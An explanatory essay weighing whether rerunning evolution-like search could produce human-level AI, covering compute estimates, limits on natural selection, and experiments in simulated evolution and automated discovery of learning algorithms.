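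With 10^41 steps in total, Levin's search gives a 100-bit program about 10^11 steps, as many operations as a human brain performs in a ten-thousandth of a second at Cotra's rate. If a program has to learn for as long as a person takes to grow up, which Cotra puts at 10^24 FLOP, the search could find it only if it were no longer than 56 bits, or seven characters of ordinary text. Even a very short program for training a neural network takes thousands of characters. A programming language with the right building blocks could make the program much shorter, but someone would need the technique to know which building blocks to include.

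Selection must therefore have favored candidates that were only partly right. A lock with 41 dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has 10^41 combinations. If it opens only when every dial is correct, guessing has almost no chance of opening it. If each dial clicks at its correct number, opening it takes at most 410 attempts. Biologists describe the same idea as a landscape in which similar genomes lie close together and fitter ones stand higher. Selection can reach a complex design if a path of small changes leads there and few of those changes reduce fitness.

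Shulman and Bostrom say that the difficulty of finding an algorithm for intelligence depends on unknown facts, such as how well a search can progress through small improvements. The history of life suggests that such a search could reach intelligence using DNA, animal bodies and the Earth's environments. If a laboratory's own encoding and simulated world offer no such path, the 10^41 operations allow at most 10^41 random guesses, about enough to find one particular string of 136 bits.

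### How much selection can learn in a generation

Even on a good landscape, selection gathers information slowly. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky considers a species in which two parents have 16 children on average. If the population stays the same size, only two of the 16 can go on to have children of their own. Cutting 16 to two means halving three times, which is three bits of selection. Those three bits are spread across all the genes, and some of that selection only removes harmful mutations from genes that already work. Yudkowsky concludes that the gene pool of a mammal species gains at most about one bit per generation.

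In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated that natural selection had accumulated about 10^8 bits of genetic information, or 12 megabytes, in our lineage since the Cambrian explosion. If the animal kingdom performed 10^41 operations in about the same period, it used 10^33 operations per bit. That figure overstates the inefficiency, because the same operations also shaped every other species. But even if ten million species had each gained 10^8 bits independently, each bit would have taken 10^26 operations, about as many as it takes to train a large AI model.

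The physicist David MacKay argued in a 2003 textbook that sex makes selection much faster. In his model, each position in the genome is either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right positions. Without sex, new variation comes only from mutation and the population gains at most about one bit per generation, whereas with sex the gain is proportional to the square root of the genome's size.

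The square root arises because inheritance works like a series of coin tosses. Suppose two parents differ at 10,000 positions, and each has the better version at half of them. A child inherits 5,000 of the better versions on average, with a standard deviation of 50, which is half the square root of 10,000. If only the better half of the children survive, they have on average about 40 more of the better versions than their parents. If the parents differ at a million positions, the gain is about 400. A single new mutation, by contrast, can improve only one position. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* accepts that information can accumulate in proportion to a square root if mating is random and selection is perfect.

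MacKay's result depends on each position in the genome adding the same amount to fitness, whatever the state of the others. In real organisms, a change in one gene may help only if another gene has already changed. Sex can break up such combinations as easily as it creates them, so the square root is a best case for sexual populations.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that does not depend on fitness adding up in this way. They measure information by how far selection changes the probabilities of evolution's outcomes from what they would be without it. If selection fixes n letters of DNA that would otherwise be random, for example, the genome gains 2n bits. Their limit is

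gain per generation ≤ k × N × C

where N is the size of the population, C measures how much fitness varies within it, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

This allows up to N times more information than the early limits did, but only if selection acts weakly on each gene. When selection is strong, much of its effect is to speed up changes that would have reached the same end anyway. In the most extreme case, only the carriers of one variant reproduce, and the population gains one bit per unit of C, whatever the population's size.

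For example, if N is 10,000, k is 2 and C is 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a population could gain 6 × 10^8 bits in a million generations, a tenth of the human genome's maximum capacity. Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions could have reversed earlier gains.

The limit also applies to evolutionary algorithms, where N is the number of candidates the computer tests in each generation. Testing ten times as many candidates allows at most ten times as much information. In the example above, 600 bits from 10,000 individuals is 0.06 bits per individual. Engineers who select more harshly make faster progress at first, but beyond a certain point they lose the diversity needed for later progress. Baez (2017) derives a related rule in *Information Geometry (Part 16)*, using a different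 measure of information. The square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness, so a population whose members are all equally fit learns nothing, and four times the variance only doubles the rate.

### Random changes and gradients

An evolutionary algorithm gets one score from each candidate it tests, while gradient descent gets a slope for every parameter. Calculating the slopes takes about twice as much computation as running the model, so a full step takes about as much as three runs, whether the model has a thousand parameters or a trillion.

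Suppose a search without slopes changes all n parameters slightly in a random direction and checks whether the error falls. Most of that change is wasted, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the best one. If the search tries k different directions and combines what it learns from them, then on average

progress from k random trials ÷ progress from one gradient step ≈ k/n

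for k up to n. This assumes that the error changes smoothly and is equally sensitive to every parameter. To match one gradient step, the search needs about n trials, which takes roughly n/3 times as much computation. For the simulated robot with 500 parameters, that is a factor of about 170. For a model with a billion parameters, it is more than 300 million.

The formula would exaggerate evolution's disadvantage if n were the number of synapses in a brain. A human brain has at least 10^14 synapses, but the genome relies on general rules, so evolution searched a much smaller space, and development and experience set the synapses. Gradient descent also needs an error that changes smoothly with the parameters, and no one can calculate the gradient of an animal's number of grandchildren with respect to its DNA. Random variation works without a gradient, and it can alter things engineers usually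 fix before training starts, such as the number of neurons, the shape of the body and the learning rule itself.

Recent work on large language models has shown that random trials can do much better than the formula predicts. Evolution strategies are methods that make copies of a model, add random noise to each copy's parameters, and move the original towards the copies that score best. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Xin Qiu and colleagues (2025) used them to adapt models with billions of parameters to an arithmetic puzzle. With only 30 noisy copies at each step, they got better results than standard reinforcement learning. According to the formula, 30 random directions out of a billion should have achieved almost nothing.

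Sadhika Malladi and colleagues had offered an explanation in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), after using a similar method to adapt models with tens of billions of parameters. A model that has already learned from a lot of text needs only small adjustments for a new task, and few directions affect its error much. If changes in the other directions do no harm, n in the formula is the number of directions that matter, which may be thousands or fewer. Qiu and colleagues also compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning, which itself relies on random trials, rather than with the exact slopes that a model gets when it learns to predict text.

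In both experiments, gradient descent had already done nearly all the learning. Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, did train a language model from scratch without gradients, but the model was small and the populations were very large. The results make it harder to say by what factor gradient descent beats evolution, because the factor depends on how many directions matter in the problem, and no one knows that number for the evolution of intelligence.

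### What an engineer could avoid

The comparison so far assumes that both methods pursue the same goal. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which natural selection wasted effort as a method of producing intelligence, and which they think an engineer running an evolutionary algorithm could avoid fairly easily:

- Natural selection favours reproduction, and it favours intelligence only when intelligence helps with that.
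- Better brains use more energy and can take longer to mature, which may outweigh the benefit of smarter behaviour.
- In a very dangerous environment, many animals die before their ability to learn has paid off.
- When selection for intelligence is weak, each improvement spreads slowly, and so do later improvements that build on it.
- A population can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. A person might notice, and could encourage more exploration or set a series of gradually harder tests.
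- Much selection acts on unrelated traits, as in the endless contest between immune systems and parasites.
- Nature keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and makes no use of the fact that some mutations have similar effects.

They could not find a basis for estimating whether an engineer would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation by avoiding all this. They also thought that the argument from evolutionary algorithms might need as many as 30 orders of magnitude.

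Reducing Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP by 5 or 10 orders of magnitude leaves 10^36 or 10^31. Reducing it by 25 leaves 10^16, which a human brain performs in ten seconds. That isn't enough to test even one candidate for intelligence, so such a large reduction is believable only if the original total was much higher. The most detailed neuron models on Shulman and Bostrom's list give a total of 3 × 10^51 FLOP, and reducing that by 25 orders of magnitude leaves 3 × 10^26, which is within a laboratory's reach today.

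Some of these savings also require more knowledge than others. An engineer can simply leave out parasites, but setting a series of gradually harder intelligence tests requires knowing what the early stages of general intelligence look like and which tests lead to the next stage. Some of the apparent waste may even have been useful, if predators and rivals made better brains worth having. An engineer who removed them would have to supply another reason for brains to improve.

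### Engineered and evolved designs

Another way to judge evolution is to compare its products with those of engineers. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) sets out a plan to do this for 32 problems, from jumping to liver function, by finding how long engineers took to match nature's best design and how efficient their first equally good design was. AI Impacts had no results when it published the plan. It later completed a study of flight, *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), which covers two animals and ten machines. The table shows average figures for five of them.

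| Flyer | Mass carried × distance, per unit of energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per unit of energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 112 | 1,490 |

The mass in the first column includes the flyer's own body. By that measure, the best machine is about 50 times as efficient as the best animal, but by distance alone, the butterfly is more than 200 times as efficient as any machine. A monarch can probably fly at least 100 kilometres on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry, according to *flights of wonder*, a post announcing the study.

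That post also reported that "Evolution mostly won", which was accurate at the time. AI Impacts originally found the albatross two to eight times as efficient as the best machine, the Boeing, when the measure took mass into account. In October 2022 the group reversed that result by adding the Zephyr, a very light solar-powered aircraft. Adding one machine changed the answer by a factor of more than a hundred, so the study is weak evidence about what either evolution or human engineering can achieve. AI Impacts also notes that neither the animals nor the machines were optimized only for saving energy. An albatross has to feed and breed, and a passenger aircraft has to carry people quickly.

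In a broader comparison, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, found that human artefacts typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture as their natural counterparts, and 10 to 1,000 times as much to run. In her report, Cotra used this finding as one reason to multiply the computation of a human lifetime by about 1,000 to estimate how much it would take to train a comparable machine.

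Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, objects to that step in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain already estimates how much work a computer would have to do to imitate it. Adding a penalty because engineers' designs are less efficient than nature's therefore counts the same disadvantage twice. Byrnes expects the true factor to be well below one once people understand how the brain learns. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but takes far longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Similarly, 30 neurons might produce a steady rhythm that a program could calculate with a single sine function.

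These comparisons are about finished designs, while the evolution anchor is about the search that produced them. A jet may use more energy than an albatross even if its designers needed a tiny fraction of the trials that evolution did. In 1903 the Wright Flyer was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross, and the Zephyr is 50 times more efficient. Engineers improved efficiency by a factor of more than 2,000 in about a century, which is very fast by evolutionary standards. But no one has counted the operations in the engineers' brains, and no one knows whether intelligence is the same kind of problem as flight.

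### GPT-3 and the bee

One popular comparison sets the compute used to train GPT-3 against the compute evolution used to produce a brain of similar power. By Cotra's estimate, GPT-3 performs about 10^12 FLOP for each second of equivalent human thought, roughly as much as a bee's brain. Social insects appeared about 150 million years ago, and by one estimate the evolution that led to them used between 10^38 and 10^44 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 FLOP. People who make this comparison conclude that evolution was 15 to 22 orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient descent, but these figures give a range of 14.5 to 20.5.

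Even the lower figure is enormous, but evolution and machine learning have produced different abilities. A bee and GPT-3 perform a similar number of operations per second, but that doesn't make them equally competent. A bee can fly, find its way home across several kilometres and tell other bees where the flowers are, while GPT-3 can write an essay. Neither can do what the other does, so there is no common level of competence at which to compare the computation used to produce them.

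The totals also cover different things. Evolution's operations produced every kind of animal alive at the time, and bees were a small part of the result. The figure for GPT-3 leaves out earlier experiments and failed runs, the work of the people who invented its architecture and learning algorithm, and everything that went into the human text it learned from.

The comparison even reverses if training corresponds to what a bee learns during its own life. A worker honeybee lives for about six weeks in summer, or 3.6 million seconds. At 10^12 FLOP/s, its brain performs about 4 × 10^18 operations in that time, roughly 1/80,000 of the number used to train GPT-3. Counting a bee's ancestry instead of its life changes the result by roughly twenty or more orders of magnitude, so the comparison means little until someone settles which of them corresponds to training.

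### Evolution as a search for ways to learn

Two critics argue that training corresponds to the learning an animal does within its lifetime. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, responds to people who expect AI's abilities to leap during training because human abilities leapt after a long period of slow evolution. He describes evolution as two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, each animal learns from experience. In the outer search, natural selection slightly changes, each generation, the genes that determine how animals learn.

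The inner search is far quicker. If a human brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation of 20 years, while evolution takes one step. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, but culture allowed people to pass some of it on. Pope calculates that even if culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

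AI developers, by contrast, have found that the best use of a given amount of computation is usually to train one large model, rather than millions of small ones with slightly different designs. OpenAI tuned its methods for GPT-4 on small models and predicted some of the large model's performance from runs that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Pope doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 took as much computation as the final run. He also cites experiments with model-agnostic meta-learning, in which an outer search prepares a network to learn new tasks quickly and an inner search, which learns those tasks, takes 10 to 40 times as much computation. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner search.

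If Pope is right, many of evolution's 10^41 operations went on seeing, moving and feeding, and on learning that was lost when each animal died. A laboratory that trains one model keeps what the model learns. This is a good reason to think that a laboratory could reach a given level of skill with far fewer operations than evolution used. But evolution's outer search also produced a brain that learns from much less data than current models need, and laboratories may still lack an equivalent.

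In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the human genome to the code for training a model, a person's lifetime learning to the training run, and the thinking adult to the trained model. Evolution, the outer search that produced the genome, then corresponds to the engineers who wrote the code. He points out that the Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but did not breed generations of flying machines and keep the ones that flew best. People also invented and wrote essentially every learning algorithm in common use.

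Byrnes thinks this is because automated search works best for programs that are too complicated for a person to write and take so little computation to run that a computer can test them millions of times. A program that recognises objects in photographs takes little computation to run, and it is too complicated to write by hand because it has to capture what thousands of things look like from every angle. A learning algorithm, however, can take weeks to run on a supercomputer, and it is simple enough for a person to write because it works by a few general principles, such as that things seen before are likely to appear again.

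GPT-3 is a partial counterexample. It can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters, and the procedure it uses to do so emerged from gradient descent rather than being written by an engineer. Byrnes acknowledges this but doubts that this kind of learning would be enough for AGI on its own. Training a language model therefore resembles evolution in giving the model ways of learning, and a lifetime in filling it with knowledge.

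The choice of analogy largely determines whether compute or technique looks like the limit. In his essay on the lifetime anchor, Byrnes explores what would follow if human intelligence depended on a learning algorithm that was fundamentally different from deep neural networks and that nobody yet understood, a premise he does not fully believe. In that case, 10^24 FLOP could be plenty to train a transformative system, and the training might plausibly cost less than ten million dollars. Cotra had doubted that so little computation could be enough, because companies could already have afforded it and had not succeeded. Byrnes answers that they could not have used an algorithm that did not exist. If his premise is true, technique has been the limit for years, and a laboratory given 10^41 operations would still lack the algorithm.

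If the laboratory used all its computation on an automated search for the missing algorithm, and each test took 10^24 operations, it could try 10^17 candidates. Random guessing would then find only 56 bits of design. To get further, the laboratory would need tests that could detect a slightly better learner long before any candidate was intelligent. It would also need a way of writing down learning algorithms in which small changes often improved them.

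## What simulated evolution has produced

People have been designing such tests and encodings for decades, so there is direct evidence of how artificial evolution responds to more computation. The results of an experiment that lacks only compute should keep improving as it gets larger, while the results of one that lacks technique should level off until someone changes the design.

### Sorting networks and their parasites

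A sorting network puts a list of numbers in order through a fixed sequence of steps. Each step compares the numbers at two positions in the list and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. For lists of 16 numbers, the best human design took 65 comparisons in 1962 and 60 by 1969.

In 1990 Daniel Hillis described using the Connection Machine, a computer he had designed with up to 65,536 simple processors, to try to evolve a sorting network. He started the search with the first 32 comparisons of the best human design. When he scored the networks on random lists, the best one took 65 comparisons. Most networks eventually passed nearly every test, so the tests no longer distinguished good networks from slightly better ones. Hillis therefore let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a small set of lists, and its score was the number of lists that the network it faced failed to sort. Whenever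 the networks became good at one kind of list, selection favoured parasites with another kind. With evolving tests, the best network took 61 comparisons.

The improvement came from a better design on the same machine, so it is evidence for technique. The result still needed one more comparison than a person's design from 21 years earlier. In 1995 Hugues Juillé used a different population-based search to match the human record of 60 comparisons without a head start, and beat the record for lists of 13.

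These were tiny computations. A run with 65,536 networks, 5,000 generations and 20 test lists for each network takes about 4 × 10^11 comparisons. In *Evolving an intelligence with the use of computers*, an interview recorded in October 2016, Hillis said he could now get millions of times more computing power than he had for this work. He didn't know if a million was enough to evolve an intelligence, since he had been "off by a million last time" and might be again. A large Connection Machine performed roughly 10^10 operations a second, or 3 × 10^17 a year. Multiplying that by a million for faster computers, and by another million in case he was off again, gives 3 × 10^29, about three trillionths of 10^41.

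Hillis was evidently counting on co-evolving parasites and similar techniques to make most of evolution's computation unnecessary. He found it strange that nobody had tried this on faster machines, and thought the work people had done on them was less interesting than the early results. If he was right, better hardware alone had led to little progress over 26 years, though perhaps only because few people had used it for this purpose.

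### Digital organisms

Hillis chose the goal of his search, but other researchers wanted evolution to continue without one. In Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, the organisms are short computer programs that copy themselves, with occasional random errors, into a shared memory. When the memory fills up, the system deletes the oldest programs and those that malfunction most. Ray wrote the first organism, which had 80 instructions. Parasites with 45 instructions soon evolved. They had no copying code and used their neighbours' instead. Some hosts then became resistant, and others evolved ways to steal the parasites' processor time. Ray had not programmed any of this ecology. But short programs copy themselves faster, so selection also made the organisms shorter, in one case down to 22 instructions.

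According to *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms*, organisms in such worlds compete either for memory or on logic and arithmetic tasks. In Avida, a successor to Tierra, a program that performs certain logic operations on the numbers it receives gets extra processor time and therefore leaves more copies.

In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to study how a complex ability evolves. The hardest operation they rewarded, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and reports where they match. It takes at least 19 instructions. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when they also rewarded eight simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded EQU alone. Each population had 3,600 programs and ran for about 10^10 instructions, so the two sets of experiments used similar amounts of computation. The rewards for simpler operations, which the researchers had designed,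 made the difference. A much larger search might have found EQU without them, but nobody knows how large it would need to be.

Avida runs out of things to reward once its organisms perform every operation on the list, and Tierra's organisms can't keep getting shorter forever. In 1998 Mark Bedau and colleagues proposed testing whether a system keeps producing useful novelty by comparing it with a "shadow" run that has the same numbers of births and deaths but chooses at random which organisms reproduce. Features that last longer than they would in the shadow run are probably useful, and a system passes the test if such features keep accumulating. They did in the fossil record, but not in the artificial worlds that Bedau's group tested. *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) reports that a later system, Geb, was the first said to pass this test, but describes Geb, like Tierra and Avida,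 as relatively simple, so a system can apparently produce endless novelty without producing much intelligence.

One way to avoid running out of challenges is to evolve them too. POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber introduced in 2019, evolves obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It alters existing courses at random and keeps a new one only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. It improves each walker on its own course and regularly tests whether a walker from another course would do better there. One walker learned to cross flat ground on one knee. A copy of it on a course with stumps had to learn to stand up, and the copy was faster than the original when POET moved it back to flat ground. POET produced walkers for courses that the same learning algorithm could not master when trained on them directly.

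A run took ten days on 256 processor cores, or at most about 2 × 10^18 operations. The original version had nearly stopped producing new solvable courses after about 20,000 rounds, because it could describe only a few kinds of obstacle. In 2020 the same group gave it an encoding that could describe landscapes of almost any shape, and new courses were still appearing after 60,000 rounds. This is unusually clear evidence of a limit on technique, because the first version levelled off while it still had compute to use and a richer encoding let it continue, although both versions produced only walkers.

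### Larger worlds and better senses

In JaxLife, a simulation by Lu and colleagues, the agents are neural networks that look for food, reshape the land, send messages and pass on altered copies of their parameters when they reproduce. They can also program robots. Lu and colleagues proved that a large enough group of these robots could carry out any computation, so in principle the agents could build anything from a conveyor belt to a computer. The researchers chose not to simulate physics and chemistry in detail because they assumed that advanced reasoning can evolve without that detail.

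In a simulation with 128 agents and 32 robots, the agents soon learned to eat almost constantly. For a while, the agents and robots maintained diagonal strips of fertile land. The researchers had programmed robots by hand to patrol and to carry agents, but they do not report any evolved behaviour as elaborate. Evolution may not favour the first steps towards complex machines, even in a world where such machines are possible.

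They also varied the number of agents from 32 to 256. With too few agents, no meaningful patterns appeared. Energy use per agent, one of their measures of complexity, stayed roughly constant in all but the largest population. With 256 agents, it rose and then crashed as the agents exhausted their main food source, and the agents hardly responded to messages. Scale changed the agents' behaviour but did not steadily make that behaviour more complex. This is weak evidence against scale, because results varied wildly with the starting conditions and the runs were small. In 65,536 steps, 256 agents make about 17 million decisions, which is only about 2 × 10^13 operations even at a million operations per decision.

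*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment from Harvard's Kempner Institute, with simulated worlds of up to 1024 by 1024 squares and more than 60,000 agents alive at once. The agents receive no reward or score. They need water, energy and "biomass", the material that makes up their bodies, and they die if they run short, if another agent kills them, or eventually of old age. An agent with enough spare resources can reproduce, and its offspring inherits its neural network with small random changes. John (2026), in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, quotes the project's leader, Aaron Walsman, as saying that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation."

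In one set of worlds, the map is a beach with water along one side. Early agents that wander onto land usually can't find their way back, so they die of thirst and leave their biomass there. The water gradually runs out of biomass, and the population shrinks. The population can recover if agents evolve what the researchers call "mining": walking inland, eating what the dead have left and returning to the water. The researchers ran each world four times with agents that could sense compass directions and four times with agents that could not. Each run lasted up to two million steps.

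| World (squares) | Starting agents | Compass: runs with mining | Compass: extinctions | No compass: runs with mining | No compass: extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1024 × 1024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
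| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Larger worlds clearly helped. The researchers also tested whether many small worlds would do as well as one large one, by dividing the same total area and number of agents among 4 worlds of 512 × 512, 16 of 256 × 256 or 64 of 128 × 128. Mining evolved in all 4 of the large worlds and 15 of the 16 medium ones, but much less reliably in the small ones, where many populations died out first. For this kind of evolution, a laboratory would do better to put its compute into one large world than to spread it over many small ones. A large population can survive early disasters, and it keeps more variety because useful variants take longer to displace all the others.

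But the compass helped more than the extra space. In a further 192 runs, Bejjani and colleagues estimated that giving a world 16 times the area made mining evolve at about 6 times the rate, while adding a compass raised the rate about 35-fold. Larger size mainly made mining evolve more reliably. With a compass, mining sometimes evolved even in the smallest world, which had 1/256 the area of the largest.

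Vision had a similar effect. In ocean worlds, where agents could also attack each other, some could see the 7 × 7 grid of squares around them. In the largest of these worlds, populations that could see averaged 63,000 agents, compared with 23,000 for blind ones. Agents that could see spent less time moving and more time eating. They attacked only about a quarter as often, but killed three times as many agents per attack. Seeing 9 × 9 squares was no better than 7 × 7, perhaps because the agents had no memory and could make little use of seeing farther.

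That lack of memory limits what this design could produce with more compute. An agent's network has about 22,500 parameters, carries nothing over from one step to the next and learns nothing during the agent's life. The researchers fixed all this in advance, and mutation can't change it. If the program ran unaltered for 10^41 operations, it might evolve superb foragers, but they still couldn't remember what they had just seen. Researchers could easily add larger networks with memory, but they would have to do so themselves or find an encoding that lets evolution do it. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* suggests that evolution may need to be able to change how genes build bodies and brains, which researchers fix by hand in most evolutionary algorithms.

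The experiment also used very little compute compared with natural evolution. Each decision takes about 45,000 operations, so 63,000 agents making 1.7 million decisions each, as in the largest ocean runs, need about 5 × 10^15 operations. That excludes simulating the world. A full run took up to 14 hours on a single H100 chip, which could have performed at most about 5 × 10^19 operations in that time. Kokotajlo's imagined evolution project would use 10^35 operations, at least 10^15 times as many.

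According to John, the group plans to spread its worlds over many chips and hopes to see behaviour like an octopus's or a bird's. Walsman asks whether this would take a whole world or only a small, well-designed environment, and says that "we don't know yet." The experiments so far suggest that good agent design should come before a larger world, but they were run at a very small scale.

### Evolving the learning algorithm

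If human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered, it may be better to evolve algorithms than animals. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried this in *AutoML-Zero*, starting from almost nothing. Each candidate is a program with three parts, which set up its memory, make a prediction and learn from the right answer. The instructions are mostly high-school mathematics, such as multiplication, sines and simple operations on vectors. In each cycle, the search picks ten programs at random, copies the best one with a random change and discards the oldest program in the population.

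Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Fitting a linear relationship is one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, yet only about one random program in 10^7 matched a standard method on it, even after the researchers restricted the instructions and program length to those of a known solution. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones.

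The researchers next searched for programs that could imitate small neural networks. When they tested each program on a single network, the evolved code contained a copy of that network's parameters. When they used many different networks, copying no longer worked, and the search produced a program that learned by gradient descent. It had reinvented backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients, although the researchers had again allowed only the instructions that backpropagation needs.

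The main experiment did not have these restrictions. It started with empty programs and used simple image-recognition tasks, each of which was to tell two categories of image apart. In 13 of 20 runs, the resulting program beat a basic neural network on pairs of categories that the search had not used. The best program classified 84.1 per cent of images correctly in a final test, compared with 82.2 per cent for the basic network. This program used several techniques that people had also invented, such as adding noise to its inputs and combining the parameters from different stages of training.

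This weakens Byrnes's argument that automated search is badly suited to finding learning algorithms because each one takes so long to test. The researchers sped up testing by shrinking the images, so that one processor core could test up to 10,000 programs a second. But some programs calculated a setting, such as the size of the learning steps, from a quantity that happened to suit the small images. That setting was wrong for full-sized images, so the researchers had to find the lines of code responsible and replace them by hand.

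The main experiment ran on 10,000 cores, and typical runs took five days. At 10^10 operations per second per core, that is at most 4 × 10^19 operations. With more compute, the search would probably have found better programs, but even with 10^41 operations, no program could have had more than 87 instructions. Programs also could not contain loops, so they had to spell out every layer of a neural network separately. The language could not express some techniques that the best image-recognition systems relied on.

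Later work concentrated on reinforcement learning and the rule for changing an agent's parameters after a reward. Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, evolved such rules as formulas. Starting from scratch on simple tasks, the search rediscovered temporal-difference learning, a standard method in which an agent corrects its earlier predictions of reward by comparing them with later ones. The search could also improve an existing algorithm.

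Other researchers found learning rules by gradient descent instead of mutation. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) trained a rule only on toy problems, but the rule also did reasonably well at Atari games. Its successor, *DiscoRL* (Oh et al., 2025), used a neural network as the rule, which at first changed the agents more or less at random. The researchers let hundreds of agents learn with this rule, each in its own environment, then calculated how to adjust the rule so that the agents would perform better, and repeated the process. The resulting rule matched or beat the best human-designed ones on several difficult benchmarks, including games that were not used to discover it. It also improved as the researchers added environments and experience.

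DiscoRL is the best evidence here that a search for learning algorithms can keep turning more compute into better results. But its search used gradients, so it is not evidence about blind selection. People also chose what the agents predict, how the rule's network works and which games to use. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that experiments of this kind can take thousands of TPU-months (a TPU is Google's AI chip). At 10^14 operations per second, a thousand TPU-months come to about 3 × 10^23 operations. That is far more than any of the evolved worlds used, but rerunning evolution would take 3 × 10^17 times as many operations by Cotra's estimate.

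### Mutations from a language model

In AutoML-Zero, a mutation might replace a multiplication with a cosine at random. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write the changes. The model reads one or more of the best programs so far and proposes a new version. A computer then runs and scores it, and a selection step determines which versions to keep.

DeepMind's FunSearch was an early example. One of its tasks was to find the largest possible set of points in an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions along each dimension, such that no three points lie on a line. It found a set of 512, beating the previous record of 496. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports that only four of 140 runs found it, so a single run would probably have missed it. In 2025 DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which can work on much longer programs.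 It found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969.

AlphaEvolve has also produced learning algorithms. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* describes its use on games in which players can't see all the relevant information, as in poker. AlphaEvolve found unintuitive methods for these games that beat the best existing ones. *RLDiscover* (2026) uses a language model's edits to improve three widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. In some cases, the evolved version completes tasks the original could not. The search saves compute by running longer tests only on promising candidates.

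These systems are so much more efficient because they make informed changes instead of random ones. Suppose a useful change takes 40 bits to specify. Random mutation would produce it about once in a trillion attempts. A programmer who has seen similar code might think of it within 1,000 attempts, as if they already knew 30 of the 40 bits. A language model can make similar guesses because it was trained on an enormous amount of code and many papers about algorithms. This efficiency comes from what people had already discovered, so a full count of the computation would include the model's training and some allowance for the human work behind the text it learned from.

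In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried to reduce this dependence by prohibiting several standard mechanisms, including temporal-difference learning, to encourage unfamiliar rules. The search produced new rules that were competitive with established algorithms, so it can do more than copy standard designs. But it did not start from scratch, because the language model's training had already supplied the concept of a learning rule, the reasons agents need to explore and the ability to write working code.

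Evolutionary search with a language model may be one of the best ways to use more compute. Its success can't show that a blind search would also succeed with enough compute, but that hardly matters to a laboratory that only wants human-level AI.

### Why nobody evolves software

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, Yampolskiy (2018) argued that nobody had ever evolved a non-trivial program from scratch without human help. He counts a program as non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. One of his examples is AI Programmer, a system whose developers said it could generate complete software programs. It took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" followed by some random characters, and about six million to evolve one that printed "I love all humans".

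AutoML-Zero's best programs might pass the one-hour test, and some programs that language models helped evolve very probably would. Yampolskiy's definition of "from scratch" rules out starting with an existing version of the program, but it doesn't rule out mutations made by a model trained on millions of other programs. His challenge to blind evolution has held up much better than his challenge to evolutionary search in general.

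He considers several explanations. He thinks it unlikely that thousands of researchers all made programming mistakes, and he would accept that Darwin's theory is wrong or incomplete only after ruling out everything else. He also doubts that artificial environments are too simple, since computer viruses live on the Internet, which is very complex. This reply is unconvincing because a virus can spread without writing better software, so the Internet's complexity doesn't reward it for doing so. Avida's populations had the same processor and instructions whether or not EQU evolved; only the rewards differed.

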